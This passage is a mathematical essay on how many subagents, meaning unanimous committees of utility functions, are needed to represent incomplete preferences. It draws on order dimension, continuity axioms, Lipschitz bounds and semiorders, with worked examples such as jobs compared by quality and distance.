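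Graph theorists spent three decades on a similar converse. A graph is a set of n points, some of them joined in pairs. Suppose each point has a code of at most c log n bits, and a fixed procedure can determine from any two codes whether their points are joined. Then there are at most 2^(cn log n) graphs, so short codes imply a small family. The implicit graph conjecture was that any family this small, up to the choice of constant, also has short codes if deleting points from a graph in the family always leaves a graph in the family. Hatami and Hatami disproved it in *The Implicit Graph Conjecture is False* (2021) by showing that, for any δ above 0, some such families need codes of at least about n^(1/2 − δ) bits. According to *Small But Unwieldy* (2023), nobody has a plausible conjecture about which families do have short codes.

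*Implicit representation of sparse hereditary families* (2022) proves that if a family has at most 2^((1/4 − ε)n²) graphs, for some fixed ε above 0, its codes need at most a constant multiple of n^(1 − δ) bits, for some δ above 0. A small family does not limit the number of subagents in a comparable way. In a standard example, each state needs a code of only about log₂ n bits, giving its number and whether it is an a or a b. The same codes work if we delete some of the states. So the standard examples and everything we can get from them by deleting states form a small family with short codes, but there is no limit on the number of subagents they need.

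### States described by a few numbers

People presumably compare world states by some rule rather than by looking up an arbitrary list. They might describe each state by a few numbers and compare those. *Degrees of Freedom Versus Dimension for Containment Orders* (Alon and Scheinerman, 1988) studies orders of this kind on sets such as disks, where one set is below another if it lies inside it. A family of sets has k *degrees of freedom* if k real numbers identify each set, and if the signs of a fixed list of polynomials in the 2k numbers for two sets determine whether one contains the other. Disks in the plane have three degrees of freedom, two for the centre and one for the radius.

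Such a family can produce only a limited number of orders. If the list has t polynomials, applying it to every ordered pair of n states gives n(n − 1)t polynomials to evaluate. But all of them depend on the same nk numbers, so their signs can't vary independently. Alon and Scheinerman adapted a theorem by Warren to show that r polynomials of degree at most d in ℓ variables have at most (8edr/ℓ)^ℓ sign patterns when r is at least ℓ. Substituting r = n(n − 1)t and ℓ = nk gives at most (Cn)^(nk) orders, where C doesn't depend on n. Written as a power of 2, this bound has an exponent that grows like kn log₂ n, instead of n²/4.

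They also found that the number of orders k subagents can produce is close, on a logarithmic scale, to the upper bound of (n!)^k when k is fixed and n is large. Their construction uses a small share of the n states as markers, which divide a k-dimensional space into (n/log n)^k cells. Each remaining state can go in any cell, and every assignment gives a different order, so the logarithm of the total is close to nk log n.

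Together, the two counts imply that a family with k degrees of freedom has too few orders to include every order that k + 1 subagents can produce. So if someone describes each world state by three numbers and compares states by a fixed rule of this kind, four subagents could represent some preferences that this person could never have. The theorem doesn't put an upper limit on how many subagents the person's actual preferences need.

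For example, suppose someone describes a job by its quality and by two coordinates for the type of work, like a point on a map. This person finds different types of jobs hard to compare, so they prefer one job to another only if it is better in quality by at least the distance between the two points. If we draw each job as a disk, with its type as the centre and its quality as the radius, they prefer one job to another when its disk contains the other's.

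We can place a thousand jobs of equal quality around a circle of radius 1 and put a better job directly across from each one. Each better job's advantage in quality is slightly less than the diameter, 2, so it is preferred to all of the original thousand except the one directly across from it, which is just too far away. This is the standard example with m = 1,000, so it needs a thousand subagents, and the same construction works for any number of pairs. *Geometric Containment Orders* (Fishburn and Trotter, 1999) lists the general result that disks can represent every standard example. With a thousand pairs, though, the advantage in quality has to be within about 0.00001 of 2, so someone who can't make such fine distinctions wouldn't have these preferences.

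The number of possible orders doesn't distinguish this person from someone with three subagents. *On the speed of algebraically defined graph classes* (2019) shows that Alon and Scheinerman's upper bound is essentially tight for disks, so the exponent for disk orders is about 3n log₂ n, the same to leading order as for committees of three. But no fixed number of subagents is enough for every disk order, whereas three are enough for every order in the committee family.

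Describing each state with more numbers doesn't always allow more complicated preferences either. Alon and Scheinerman consider horizontal rays that all point to the right, each identified by the two coordinates of its starting point. One ray contains another only if they are at the same height, so the rays can produce only separate chains of states. They can't produce the order on the four pizzas, which needs just two subagents.

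### What would limit the committee

A small change to how the person compares jobs does limit the size of the committee. Suppose they measure the difference in type by whichever coordinate differs more, instead of by straight-line distance. The disks then become squares with sides parallel to the axes, and four subagents are enough for any number of jobs, even though each job still takes three numbers to describe. The subagents' utilities are quality plus the first coordinate, quality minus the first coordinate, and the same two for the second coordinate. If none of these falls when the person switches from one job to another, the new job's advantage in quality is at least as large as the difference in either coordinate. Fishburn and Trotter show more generally that regular polygons with n sides and a fixed orientation never need more than n subagents.

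The reply's inference needs a restriction like this one, which limits the dimension directly by guaranteeing that a fixed number of complete rankings will reproduce the preferences. Ruling out standard examples isn't enough. Suppose someone has a low and a high estimate of each state's value, and prefers y to x exactly when the low estimate for y is above the high estimate for x. Such preferences, called *interval orders*, can't contain a standard example with even two pairs. If b_2 is preferred to a_1 and b_1 is preferred to a_2, then the b preferred to the a with the higher high estimate must be preferred to both a's, which a standard example forbids.

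Even so, Bogart, Rabinovitch and Trotter (1976) proved that no fixed number of subagents is enough for every interval order. The number needed rises slowly at first. If the estimates are whole numbers from 0 to 10, three subagents can represent the preferences among all 66 possible pairs of estimates, but extending the range to 11 gives 78 pairs and requires a fourth subagent.

A large committee may also have a short description. In the version of the job example with straight-line distance, we can use one subagent for each direction on the map. Each subagent's utility is the job's quality plus how far the job lies in that direction. A change of job leaves no subagent worse off exactly when the gain in quality is at least the distance moved. This committee has infinitely many members, but a single formula describes them all, so someone could understand these preferences without examining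 each member.

Conversely, a single subagent can be too complicated for a brain to store. With forty-five features, specifying one of the possible complete rankings takes about 1.5 × 10^15 bits, roughly twice the estimated capacity of the neocortex. The storage limit therefore rules out most committees with one subagent but allows some with many millions, so the number of subagents doesn't measure how complex a person's values are. The commenter's worry that the subagents might outnumber the atoms in the world is serious if each subagent is a separate physical part of a mind. If the subagents are only rankings that a formula generates, a brain needs to store only the formula.

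## Does continuity limit the number of subagents?

Continuity in its strongest usual sense limits the committee to a single subagent, but the weaker senses that allow unranked states set no limit. The reply under *Why Subagents?* gives continuity as its first reason for thinking human preferences are special, since a person's utilities shouldn't jump when the world changes gradually. Economists have used the same idea since the 1940s, and small differences in its definition matter a great deal when preferences are incomplete.

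### What "continuous" can mean

Any definition of continuity depends on which states count as close together. Suppose we describe each state with a few real numbers, such as a job's pay and the free time it leaves, and count two states as close if their numbers are close.

The usual strong version of continuity has two conditions. The first concerns weak preferences. If a sequence of states approaches y, and every state in it is at least as good as x, then y is at least as good as x. The second concerns strict preferences. If y is preferred to x, then every state close enough to y is also preferred to x. Both conditions must also hold with the preferences reversed. In topological terms, the states at least as good as x form a *closed* set, which contains all its limits, and the states better than x form an *open* set, which contains every state close enough to any of its members.

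For complete preferences, the two halves are equivalent. Any state that is not at least as good as x is worse than x, so the set of states at least as good as x is closed exactly when the set of states worse than x is open. When some pairs are unranked, a state can also fail to be at least as good as x by being incomparable to it, so the two halves are no longer equivalent.

*The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2021) argues that economics has no standard continuity assumption and sorts the versions into three families. *Section continuity* is the version just described, which holds one state, x, fixed. *Graph continuity* lets both states vary at once. *Scalar continuity* covers only changes along straight lines between states or in the probabilities of a gamble.

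Preferences can be continuous along every straight line and still jump. This would be true of someone with the utility function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁x₂²/(x₁² + x₂⁴), with f = 0 at the origin. Uyanik and Khan use this example, which Genocchi and Peano published in 1884. Along every straight line through the origin, f shrinks smoothly to 0. Along the curve x₁ = x₂², however, f equals 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it drops to 0.

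### Why the strong version leaves one subagent

Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that the strong version rules out unranked states. His theorem concerns a preorder on a *connected* space, which is a space we can't divide into two non-empty open parts. The set of all combinations of pay and free time is an example. If the preorder satisfies both halves of section continuity and contains at least one strict preference, it is complete.

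The proof begins with any strict preference, say for y over x. Let S be the set of states that are better than x or worse than y. S is open by the second half of continuity. If we relax the condition to "at least as good as x, or at most as good as y", the resulting set is closed by the first half. The relaxed set is still S, because any new member would have to tie with x or y. A state that ties with x is worse than y, and a state that ties with y is better than x, so either would already be in S. S is therefore both open and closed, and in a connected space only the empty set and the whole space are both. Since S contains x and y, it is the whole space, so every state is better than x or worse than y.

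Suppose now that two states v and w are incomparable. By the result just proved, v is better than x or worse than y. Assume v is better than x, since the other case is symmetric. Applied to the preference for v over x, the same result implies that w is better than x or worse than v. Since v and w are incomparable, w must be better than x. The states worse than both v and w therefore form an open set that contains x. This set is also closed, because relaxing "worse than both" to "at most as good as both" again adds no states. A state that tied with v and was at most as good as w would make w at least as good as v, contradicting their incomparability. So the set is the whole space, including v, which would make v worse than itself.

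Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, point out that the argument combines a fact about orders (certain sets are equal) with a fact about topology (such a set must be either empty or the whole space). If preferences are transitive and continuous and the space is connected, one strict preference is enough to imply that every pair is ranked. If finitely many real numbers also describe each state, a theorem of Debreu implies that a single continuous utility function represents the preferences.

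Preferences may still have to be complete when the space is split into disconnected pieces. A person's life may contain yes/no features, such as whether they have children, with no gradual path from one answer to the other. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, extend Schmeidler's theorem to this case. Preferences that are transitive and continuous in the strong sense must be complete if each piece contains at least one strict preference and every two pieces have at least one ranked pair between them. The paper also proves a converse to Schmeidler's theorem, which is that any disconnected space admits some incomplete preferences that meet all his other conditions.

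### Two goods and a veto

Ordinary incomplete preferences violate the strong version of continuity. Suppose a committee has one subagent for pay and one for free time. A person earning 40,000 a year with 30 free hours a week is offered a job that pays 50,000 with the same free time. The pay subagent gains and the other loses nothing, so the committee strictly prefers the new job. But if the new job came with any less free time, even by one second, the free-time subagent would veto the change and the two jobs would be incomparable.

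The table shows which requirements this committee meets. The last two rows are scalar versions.

| Requirement | What it demands | Pay and free time |
|---|---|---|
| Closed sections (first half) | A limit of states at least as good as x is at least as good as x | Holds |
| Open strict sections (second half) | States close enough to one that is better than x are also better than x | Fails |
| Closed graph | Like the first row, but x may vary too | Holds |
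| Mixture-continuity | Like the first row, but only along straight lines | Holds |
| Archimedean property | If y is better than x, so is a mixture of y with a small enough share of any third state | Fails |

We could try to satisfy the second half by counting a job as better only if it has both more pay and more free time, and leaving all other pairs of different jobs unranked. Tiny changes can then no longer undo a strict preference. But consider jobs that pay 50,000 and offer 30 hours and one second, 30 hours and half a second, and so on. Each is better than the old job, but the job they approach, with exactly 30 hours, is unranked against it, so the first half fails. Schmeidler's theorem implies that every such attempt will violate at least one half, because the space is connected and the preferences are transitive and incomplete.

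### Which half is it reasonable to give up?

Most economists who study incomplete preferences keep the first half and drop the second. Gerasimou objected in 2013 that this makes preferences *fragile*, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the two options can turn at least one strict preference into incomparability. Khan and Uyanık report that he considered this undesirable in a person or a society, and thought that a strict preference so easily lost was doubtful in the first place. He also doubted that fragility describes people accurately. Khan and Uyanık call preferences *flimsy* if they have the opposite defect, where some pair is incomparable although pairs arbitrarily close to it are ranked. On a connected space, incomplete preferences that keep the second half must be flimsy.

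Fragility is less damaging to the committee model than Gerasimou's objection suggests. In the job example, a tiny change can undo a strict preference only if the two jobs have exactly equal pay or exactly equal free time. If the new job is even slightly better in both respects, a small enough change will not undo the preference. The assumption that the free-time subagent would veto the loss of even one second is more doubtful. People do refuse some trades however small the amounts, but they probably would not refuse one over a second of free time.

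Another response to the theorem is that the conflict depends partly on what "strictly better" means. According to Giarlotta and Watson, Karni showed in 2011 that incomplete preferences can have all the continuity properties under a nonstandard definition of preference. For example, suppose one job is strictly better than another only if it has more of both free time and pay, and job y is at least as good as job x if every job strictly better than y is also strictly better than x. If neither good has an upper limit, this means that y has at least as much of each. The strict preference is now open and the weak preference is closed, yet many jobs remain unranked. Schmeidler's proof no longer applies because it assumes that if y is at least as good as x, and x isn't at least as good as y, then y is strictly better. Under the new definitions, a job with equal free time and higher pay meets both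 conditions but isn't strictly better.

Theorists also dispute whether the strong version can be tested. No finite set of choices can contradict continuity by itself, so some have treated it as a purely technical assumption. Khan and Uyanık reply that it has testable consequences when combined with other assumptions. Given transitivity and a connected space, a single strict preference and a single incomparable pair refute the strong version. The strong version therefore can't be the special structure that keeps the number of subagents small for someone who has incomparable states, because it rules out such states under these conditions.

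### Continuous utilities in unlimited numbers

The first half, in its graph form, requires that if y₁, y₂ and so on approach y, x₁, x₂ and so on approach x, and each yᵢ is at least as good as xᵢ, then y is at least as good as x. Every committee whose members have continuous utilities satisfies this, whatever its size, because a member who ranks each yᵢ at least as high as xᵢ also ranks y at least as high as x. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) gives an example that violates the condition, a preorder on two parallel lines in which every state in a sequence is better than a fixed state, but the limit of the sequence isn't. No set of continuous utilities, finite or infinite, can represent this preorder.

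Levin proved that the condition is also sufficient in the spaces of interest here. His theorem, which Minguzzi (2009) states in *Time functions as utilities*, covers any closed preorder on a locally compact Hausdorff space with a countable base, such as the space of all lists of k real numbers. For any such preorder, some continuous function gives tied states equal values and preferred states higher ones. Minguzzi credits Evren and Ok with noticing that Levin's proof also implies that y is at least as good as x exactly when every such function gives y at least as high a value as x. He calls this the continuous counterpart of Szpilrajn's theorem, the result behind the committee construction for finitely many states.

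*On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) examines which preference relations have such representations. If the utilities can be discontinuous, every preorder has one. We can assign each state z a subagent whose utility is 1 for every state at least as good as z and 0 for all other states. If y is at least as good as x, no subagent's utility falls in going from x to y. If it isn't, the utility of the subagent for x falls from 1 to 0. Requiring continuity removes these jumps, but no step in the argument reduces the number of subagents.

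Evren and Ok found the requirements surprisingly weak in general, except when the set of utilities must be finite. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) restates their sufficient condition for that case. If preferences are semicontinuous (a one-sided form of continuity) and "near-complete" (roughly, there is a cap on how many states can all be unranked against one another), then finitely many semicontinuous utilities are enough. The pay-and-leisure committee has no such cap, but like the committee for lives and beauty it needs only two subagents, so near-completeness doesn't explain why ordinary committees are small.

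### Distance and level

The job-seeker's preferences are continuous in this weaker sense. The job-seeker accepts a change exactly when the quality level t rises by at least the distance between the two types of work. The gain in t and the distance both vary continuously with the states, and an "at least" inequality that holds along a convergent sequence also holds at its limit, so the preorder is closed.

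These preferences contain standard examples of any size, arranged around a circle, and a small one needs no fine distinctions. For example, suppose six states a₁ to a₆ are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 at level 0, and six states b₁ to b₆ are on the same circle at level 1.8, with each bᵢ directly opposite aᵢ. The distance between aᵢ and bᵢ is 2, which exceeds the gain of 1.8, so they are unranked. Each bᵢ is at most 1.73 from every other a, so it is preferred to all of them. These twelve states therefore need six subagents.

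The example doesn't depend on the fragility that Gerasimou criticised. Every comparison in it has some margin, and the narrowest is between 1.73 and 1.8. We could shift each of the twelve positions by up to 0.01 in any direction, and each level by up to 0.01, without changing the pattern.

With m evenly spaced points, the longest distance that has to count as short enough is 2cos(π/m), and any level between this number and 2 gives the standard example with m pairs. Because m can be arbitrarily large, no finite committee can represent the person's preferences over the whole space. An infinite committee with one subagent for each direction can, and each subagent's utility is continuous and, in fact, as smooth as a function can be.

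If the points lay on a line instead of in a plane, two subagents would be enough, with utilities t + x and t − x, and the preferences would be continuous in the same sense. The plane requires infinitely many subagents because the extra dimension allows movement in infinitely many directions.

Physicists know this ordering well. If t is time, in units where light travels one unit of distance per unit of time, then b comes after a exactly when a signal from a could reach b. Minguzzi applied Levin's theorem to the causal order of spacetime, where each continuous utility assigns a time to every event. He found that relativists and economists had developed much the same concepts without any contact that he knew of.

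### Preferences over gambles

Under risk, people choose among lotteries, which assign a probability to each prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that someone whose preferences over lotteries are complete and meet a few further conditions acts to maximise the expected value of a single utility function. They conceded that completeness was doubtful and remarked that without it one might get a utility with several components, but they did not develop the idea. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory on a single utility function that gives the preferred of two lotteries a higher expected value and gives tied lotteries the same expected value. As with Wentworth's "weak" utility function, one can't tell from this function which pairs were unranked.

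Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok recovered the unranked pairs in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), which appeared in a journal in 2004. They assume a preorder over lotteries and two conditions. *Independence* requires that if lottery p is at least as good as q, this remains true when we mix the same share of a third lottery into both. Their continuity condition is the closed graph. The prizes may form any compact metric space, which includes every finite set. The theorem is that the two conditions hold exactly when some set U of continuous utility functions exists such that

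p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. This is the unanimity rule again, with a committee of expected-utility maximisers.

Geometry explains the theorem when there are finitely many prizes. Subtracting the probabilities in q from those in p gives a list of changes that add up to zero. The two conditions imply that whether p is at least as good as q depends only on the direction of this change, not on its size or the starting lottery. If the person would accept each of two changes, they would also accept their sum. So the acceptable changes form a convex cone, and continuity makes the cone closed. By a standard theorem, any closed convex cone is the intersection of half-spaces, each bounded by a flat surface through the origin. Each half-space contains the changes that do not lower the expected value of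 one utility function, which are the changes that one subagent would not veto.

The number of subagents is therefore the number of half-spaces needed to define the cone. With three prizes, the changes lie in a plane, where a cone has at most two edges, and three subagents are always enough. With four prizes, the changes fill a three-dimensional space, where a cone can be round.

To build a round one, place prizes A, B and C at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, and place D at the centre. A lottery's location is the average of the prizes' positions, weighted by their probabilities in the lottery, and its level is twice its chance of D. Suppose the person accepts p in exchange for q exactly when p's level exceeds q's by at least the distance between their locations. They prefer D to each of the other prizes, because the difference in level is 2 and the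 distance is 1, but they can't rank A, B and C against one another. Mixing the same third lottery into both p and q shrinks the difference in level and the distance in the same proportion, so independence holds. The graph is closed for the same reason as before.

This is the distance-and-level cone again, and a small copy of the twelve-state example fits among the lotteries. We shrink the circle to a radius of 0.2 and give the a's a 10 percent chance of D and the b's a 28 percent chance. Then a₁, nearest to A, has about a 43 percent chance of A and 23 percent each of B and C, while b₁, on the opposite side, has about an 11 percent chance of A and 31 percent each of B and C. Going from a₁ to b₁ raises the level by 0.36 but moves the location by 0.4, so the person declines. The other five a's are each at most 0.35 from b₁, so the person accepts a move from any of them to b₁. With more points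 on the circle and a level gain closer to 0.4, we get standard examples of any size, so four prizes are enough to require infinitely many subagents.

The subagent for the direction of A gives A a utility of 1, B and C −½ each, and D 2. The others also give D 2 but assign different utilities to A, B and C. No other choice of utilities would let us use finitely many subagents. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove that two sets of utilities represent the same preferences only if they generate the same closed cone, once we allow for adding constants. The cone here is round, and finitely many utilities always generate one with flat sides. The same paper shows that we can choose subagents that can be listed in a sequence, so we need only the smallest kind of infinity.

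The version of continuity also matters under risk. In 2011, Dubra proved a version of Schmeidler's theorem for lotteries over finitely many prizes. *Completeness and transitivity of preferences on mixture sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2019) shows that mixture-continuity and the Archimedean property together exclude preferences that are transitive but incomplete. This result does not rule out the four-prize preferences, because they violate the Archimedean property. If the gain in level exactly equals the distance, mixing in a tiny share of the wrong prize undoes the preference. With infinitely many prizes, the version of continuity also matters for whether a committee exists. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) notes that independence and mixture-continuity are generally not sufficient for one when the alternatives form an infinite-dimensional space.

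Keeping the second half of continuity instead doesn't reduce the number of subagents either. Evren (2014), in *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations*, observes that the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok typically yields some utilities that don't respect strict preferences, as when the free-time subagent was indifferent to a raise. He characterises the preferences that a compact set of utilities can represent when every utility in the set respects strict preferences and ties. The four-prize example fits this description if we require the gain in level to be strictly greater than the distance. None of the comparisons in the standard examples depends on exact equality, so they still hold, and the person still needs infinitely many subagents.

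### Finitely many states

Continuity doesn't restrict preferences if there are only finitely many states and we treat them as separate points. No sequence of different states can approach a limit, so every set of states is both open and closed. All preorders then satisfy the strong version of continuity, including a typical order on 1,024 states, which needs about 256 subagents. Schmeidler's theorem doesn't apply, because a set of separate points isn't connected.

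Suppose the finite states are a sample from a continuous world, and the person's preferences over that whole world must be continuous in the weaker sense. This requirement still permits every partial order on finitely many states and every committee size, even if a single real number describes the world. Given any such order and a smallest committee that reproduces it, we can place the states at different points along a line, plot each subagent's utilities as heights above those points, and join the heights with straight segments. Each subagent then has a continuous utility over the whole line, so the committee's preferences form a closed preorder that matches the original order exactly on the original states.

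The joined-up utilities may have to rise and fall between neighbouring states hundreds of times. Placing the states closer together makes each rise and fall steeper, but continuity alone doesn't limit how steep they can be.

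## Does it help if small changes can matter only a little?

Capping how steeply a person's utilities can change does not limit the number of subagents needed to represent their preferences unless the subagents also ignore very small gains and losses. With both assumptions, a finite number of subagents is enough, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions that describe a state. Three subagents are always enough for someone who has a single scale of value and misses differences below a fixed threshold.

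### Utilities have no unit

A utility function u obeys a Lipschitz bound of L if, for every two states x and y,

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is the distance between the states. This is the bound that the reply under *Why Subagents?* expected human utilities to obey. It is stricter than continuity. The square root of pay, for example, is a continuous utility, but near zero pay it rises more steeply than any fixed L allows.

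A subagent with this utility ranks jobs in the same order as one whose utility equals pay, and that second utility obeys the bound with L = 1. Only the ranking matters under the unanimity rule, because a subagent vetoes any change that lowers its utility, however small the drop. We can therefore replace a steep utility with a gentler one that ranks the states the same way.

With finitely many states, we can always make the utilities satisfy a bound L on their slope by dividing them by a large enough number. Suppose 1,024 states lie evenly spaced along a line of length 1, and each subagent's utility is a state's position in its ranking, from 1 to 1,024. At worst, two neighbouring states are at opposite ends of a ranking, so the utility changes by 1,023 over a distance of 1/1,023, a slope of just over a million. If we divide every utility by 1,023², they all satisfy the bound with L = 1, and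 the committee vetoes the same changes as before. A typical order on these states still needs about 256 subagents. This also works for gambles, because dividing a utility by a positive constant doesn't change how a subagent ranks lotteries by expected value.

The bound does exclude some rankings when the states form a continuum. One example comes from a utility along a line that is as jagged as the path of a particle in Brownian motion, which typically moves a distance of 1/k in a time of about 1/k². If we divide the range of this utility into k equal steps, the utility crosses each step somewhere on the line within a distance of about 1/k². A Lipschitz utility with the same ranking could rise by at most about L/k² over each step, and so by at most about L/k over the whole range. Since k can be as large as we like, the Lipschitz utility couldn't rise at all and would rank every state equally,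 so no Lipschitz utility has this ranking.

Excluding very jagged rankings still allows large committees. The job-seeker who weighs quality against distance on a map needs infinitely many subagents, even though all their utilities satisfy the same bound, with L = √2.

### A smallest difference that counts

The bound has more effect if we add a smallest difference in utility, ε, that a subagent will act on. The units of utility then no longer matter, because multiplying every utility by ten also multiplies L and ε by ten, so L/ε stays the same. If two states are closer than ε/L, no subagent's utility can differ between them by as much as ε, so we can treat them as one state.

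We can use this to estimate the number of subagents, though the derivation is rough and not a published theorem. Suppose D numbers between 0 and 1 describe each state, so the states fill a D-dimensional unit cube. Let the distance between two states be the largest difference between them in any one of these numbers. We can divide the cube into about (L/ε)^D cells with sides of length ε/L and replace every state with the centre of its cell. This shifts each utility by at most ε/2, and so shifts the difference in utility between two states by at most ε. The simplified preferences can therefore disagree with the original ones only about changes in which the worst-affected subagent gains or loses no more than ε.

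Hiraguchi's theorem implies that the simplified preferences need at most half as many subagents as there are cells. The table gives this limit for L = 1, meaning no utility varies by more than 1 over the whole cube.

| Dimensions | Cells, ε = 0.1 | Most subagents needed | Cells, ε = 0.5 | Most subagents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 5 × 10^9 | 1,024 | 512 |
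| 100 | 10^100 | 5 × 10^99 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^29 |

With ε = 0.5, the subagents distinguish only between the low half and the high half of each dimension, which is equivalent to describing the world with D yes/no features. Even with subagents this insensitive, an extremely large number of them may be needed when D is 100.

Hiraguchi's limit is for the worst possible order, which our assumptions allow. For 2m states, with m at least 4, that order is the standard example. Trotter reports in *Dimension for Posets and Chromatic Number for Graphs* that Kimble proved no other order on 2m states needs m subagents. Our assumptions in fact allow every order on the centres of the cells. We can reproduce any such order with one subagent for each centre, as in the argument for Evren and Ok's result, but with utilities of ε and 0 instead of 1 and 0. These utilities differ by at most ε between any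 two centres, and the centres are at least ε/L apart, so the bound holds there. For the states in between, each utility can fall at a rate of L with distance from the nearest centre where it equals ε, until it reaches 0.

So the two assumptions merge states that are close together, but they don't restrict preferences among states that are far enough apart. Some preferences may still need far fewer subagents than the limit. For instance, if all types of work lie within a circle of radius 1, ten of the job-seeker's infinitely many subagents are enough to veto every change that would make any of the others worse off by more than 0.1.

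### Which distance?

Whether people's utilities obey a Lipschitz bound depends on how we measure the distance between states, which the reply didn't specify. If we use physical distance, such as how much matter would have to move, and how far, to turn one state into the other, then a tiny change can matter a great deal. Pressing one key instead of its neighbour while entering a launch code moves a finger by a couple of centimetres and may determine whether a missile launches. To allow for this, L would have to be so large that the bound excluded very little. Physical distance also counts changes that nobody cares about, such as stirring the air in an empty room, and these add a huge number of irrelevant dimensions to D.

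If a world state includes everything that happens afterwards, the two launch-code states are much further apart, because one of them includes the missile's flight and its consequences. Including later events doesn't help when people care about something that leaves little physical trace. Someone may care very much whether a wedding ring is the original or an identical replacement, though the two histories differ only in which of two similar pieces of metal ended up in a drawer.

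We can also measure the distance between two states by counting the yes/no features on which they differ. The Lipschitz bound then means that changing one feature changes a utility by at most L. If L is at least ε, a single feature can matter enough for a subagent to act on it. No states merge, and every order over the 2^N states is still possible.

Suppose instead that ε is ten times L, so that subagents ignore any change to fewer than ten features. We can choose one state, discard every other state that differs from it in fewer than ten features, choose another from those left, and so on. With 300 features, each choice removes at most about 5 × 10^16 of the 2 × 10^90 states. We can therefore choose at least 4 × 10^73 states, any two of which differ in at least ten features. The assumptions allow every order on these states, including one that needs 2 × 10^73 subagents.

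We could also define the distance between two states as the largest difference in utility that any subagent finds between them. This puts the launch-code states far apart, as it should. But every committee then obeys the bound with L = 1, so assuming the bound would not restrict what a person's preferences could be. For the bound to be informative, the distance has to be defined independently of those preferences. The reply referred to people's models of the world, so the intended distance may be between states as a person represents them.

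Whatever the distance, the number of dimensions that people care about matters far more than the exact value of L. If every subagent ignores all but three of a hundred dimensions, the limit for ε = 0.1 falls from 5 × 10^99 to 500. Doubling ε to 0.2 with all hundred dimensions lowers it only to about 4 × 10^69.

### One scale with a threshold

Small differences may also fail to matter because people can't perceive them. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gives the example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose we prepare 401 cups, increasing the sugar from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and has no preference between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

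In a *semiorder*, one state is preferred to another exactly when its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose three states have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the threshold is 1. The person prefers the third state to the first, because their values differ by 1.2, which is more than the threshold. The middle state differs from each of the others by only 0.6, so it is unranked against both. It can't be tied with both, because then the first and third states would also be tied.

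Two subagents can represent these preferences. Both prefer the third state to the first, but one ranks the middle state highest and the other ranks it lowest. Neither subagent stands for a separate concern, since the person has only one scale of value. The model represents the limits of one person's perception as a disagreement between two subagents. So even if it takes two or three subagents to represent someone's preferences, that person may not have two or three competing values.

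Under the unanimity rule, the coffee drinker will also refuse to swap a cup for a neighbouring one, because some subagent objects. Someone who can't taste the difference might as well accept. But a person who accepts every such swap can go from one cube of sugar to five in 400 steps, and would then pay to return to the first cup. They could lose money this way repeatedly, even though their strict preferences contain no cycle. The committee avoids the loss by refusing swaps that the person has no noticeable reason to refuse.

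Rabinovitch proved in *The dimension of semiorders* (1978) that three subagents are enough for every semiorder, no matter how many states it ranks. *On-line version of Rabinovitch theorem for proper intervals* (Bosek, Kloch and colleagues, 2011) gives a short proof. Each state can be represented as an interval that starts at its value and is one threshold long, so that one state is preferred to another exactly when its interval lies entirely above the other's.

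If the threshold is 1, we can shift the scale slightly so that each interval contains exactly one whole number, and group the states by that number. States in the same group are unranked because their intervals overlap. States whose numbers differ by two or more are ranked because their intervals can't overlap. The subagents therefore need to disagree about every pair within a group, and about the pairs in neighbouring groups whose intervals overlap.

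The first subagent scores each state in an even-numbered group by the top of its interval and each state in an odd-numbered group by the bottom. The second subagent does the opposite. When two intervals from neighbouring groups overlap, the first subagent ranks the even group's state higher, and the second ranks the odd group's state higher. The third subagent ranks the groups in numerical order but reverses the first subagent's ranking within each group, so the two disagree about every pair in a group. All three subagents respect the person's strict preferences, because an interval that lies entirely above another has a higher whole number, and every point in it is higher.

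Here are the three subagents for the states in the example, after shifting the scale by 0.1.

| Original value | Shifted interval | Group | First subagent's score | Second subagent's score | Third subagent's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Middle |
| 0.6 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | Lowest |
| 1.2 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | Highest |

All three subagents put the third state above the first. The first subagent puts the middle state between those two states, the second puts it above both, and the third puts it below both. Two subagents would be enough here, but some semiorders need three. Rabinovitch found that every semiorder that needs three contains at least one of four small patterns.

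A person doesn't encounter all possible states at once, though. If new states arrive one at a time and no subagent can revise its ranking of the earlier ones, the person may need more subagents. Bosek and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player presents the states and another maintains the rankings. Three subagents are still enough if each state arrives with its interval and all the intervals have the same length. If the intervals can have different lengths, but none can lie inside another, four are enough and sometimes necessary.

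If each state arrives without an interval, we learn only how it compares with the earlier states, and the number is no longer fixed. According to earlier results that Bosek and colleagues list, the number needed in the worst case is then between four-thirds and twice the size of the largest set of mutually unranked states. The complete preferences still need only three subagents, but we may not be able to find them without seeing all the states first.

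### Thresholds that vary

Three subagents can be enough even when the threshold isn't the same everywhere. By Weber's law (1834), the smallest noticeable increase in a stimulus is proportional to its current level. If someone notices a difference in pay only when it exceeds 5 percent, their threshold is 2,000 when they earn 40,000 and 5,000 when they earn 100,000. But on a logarithmic scale the threshold is constant, so the preferences form a semiorder. More generally, an order is a semiorder whenever we can represent it by intervals none of which lies inside another.

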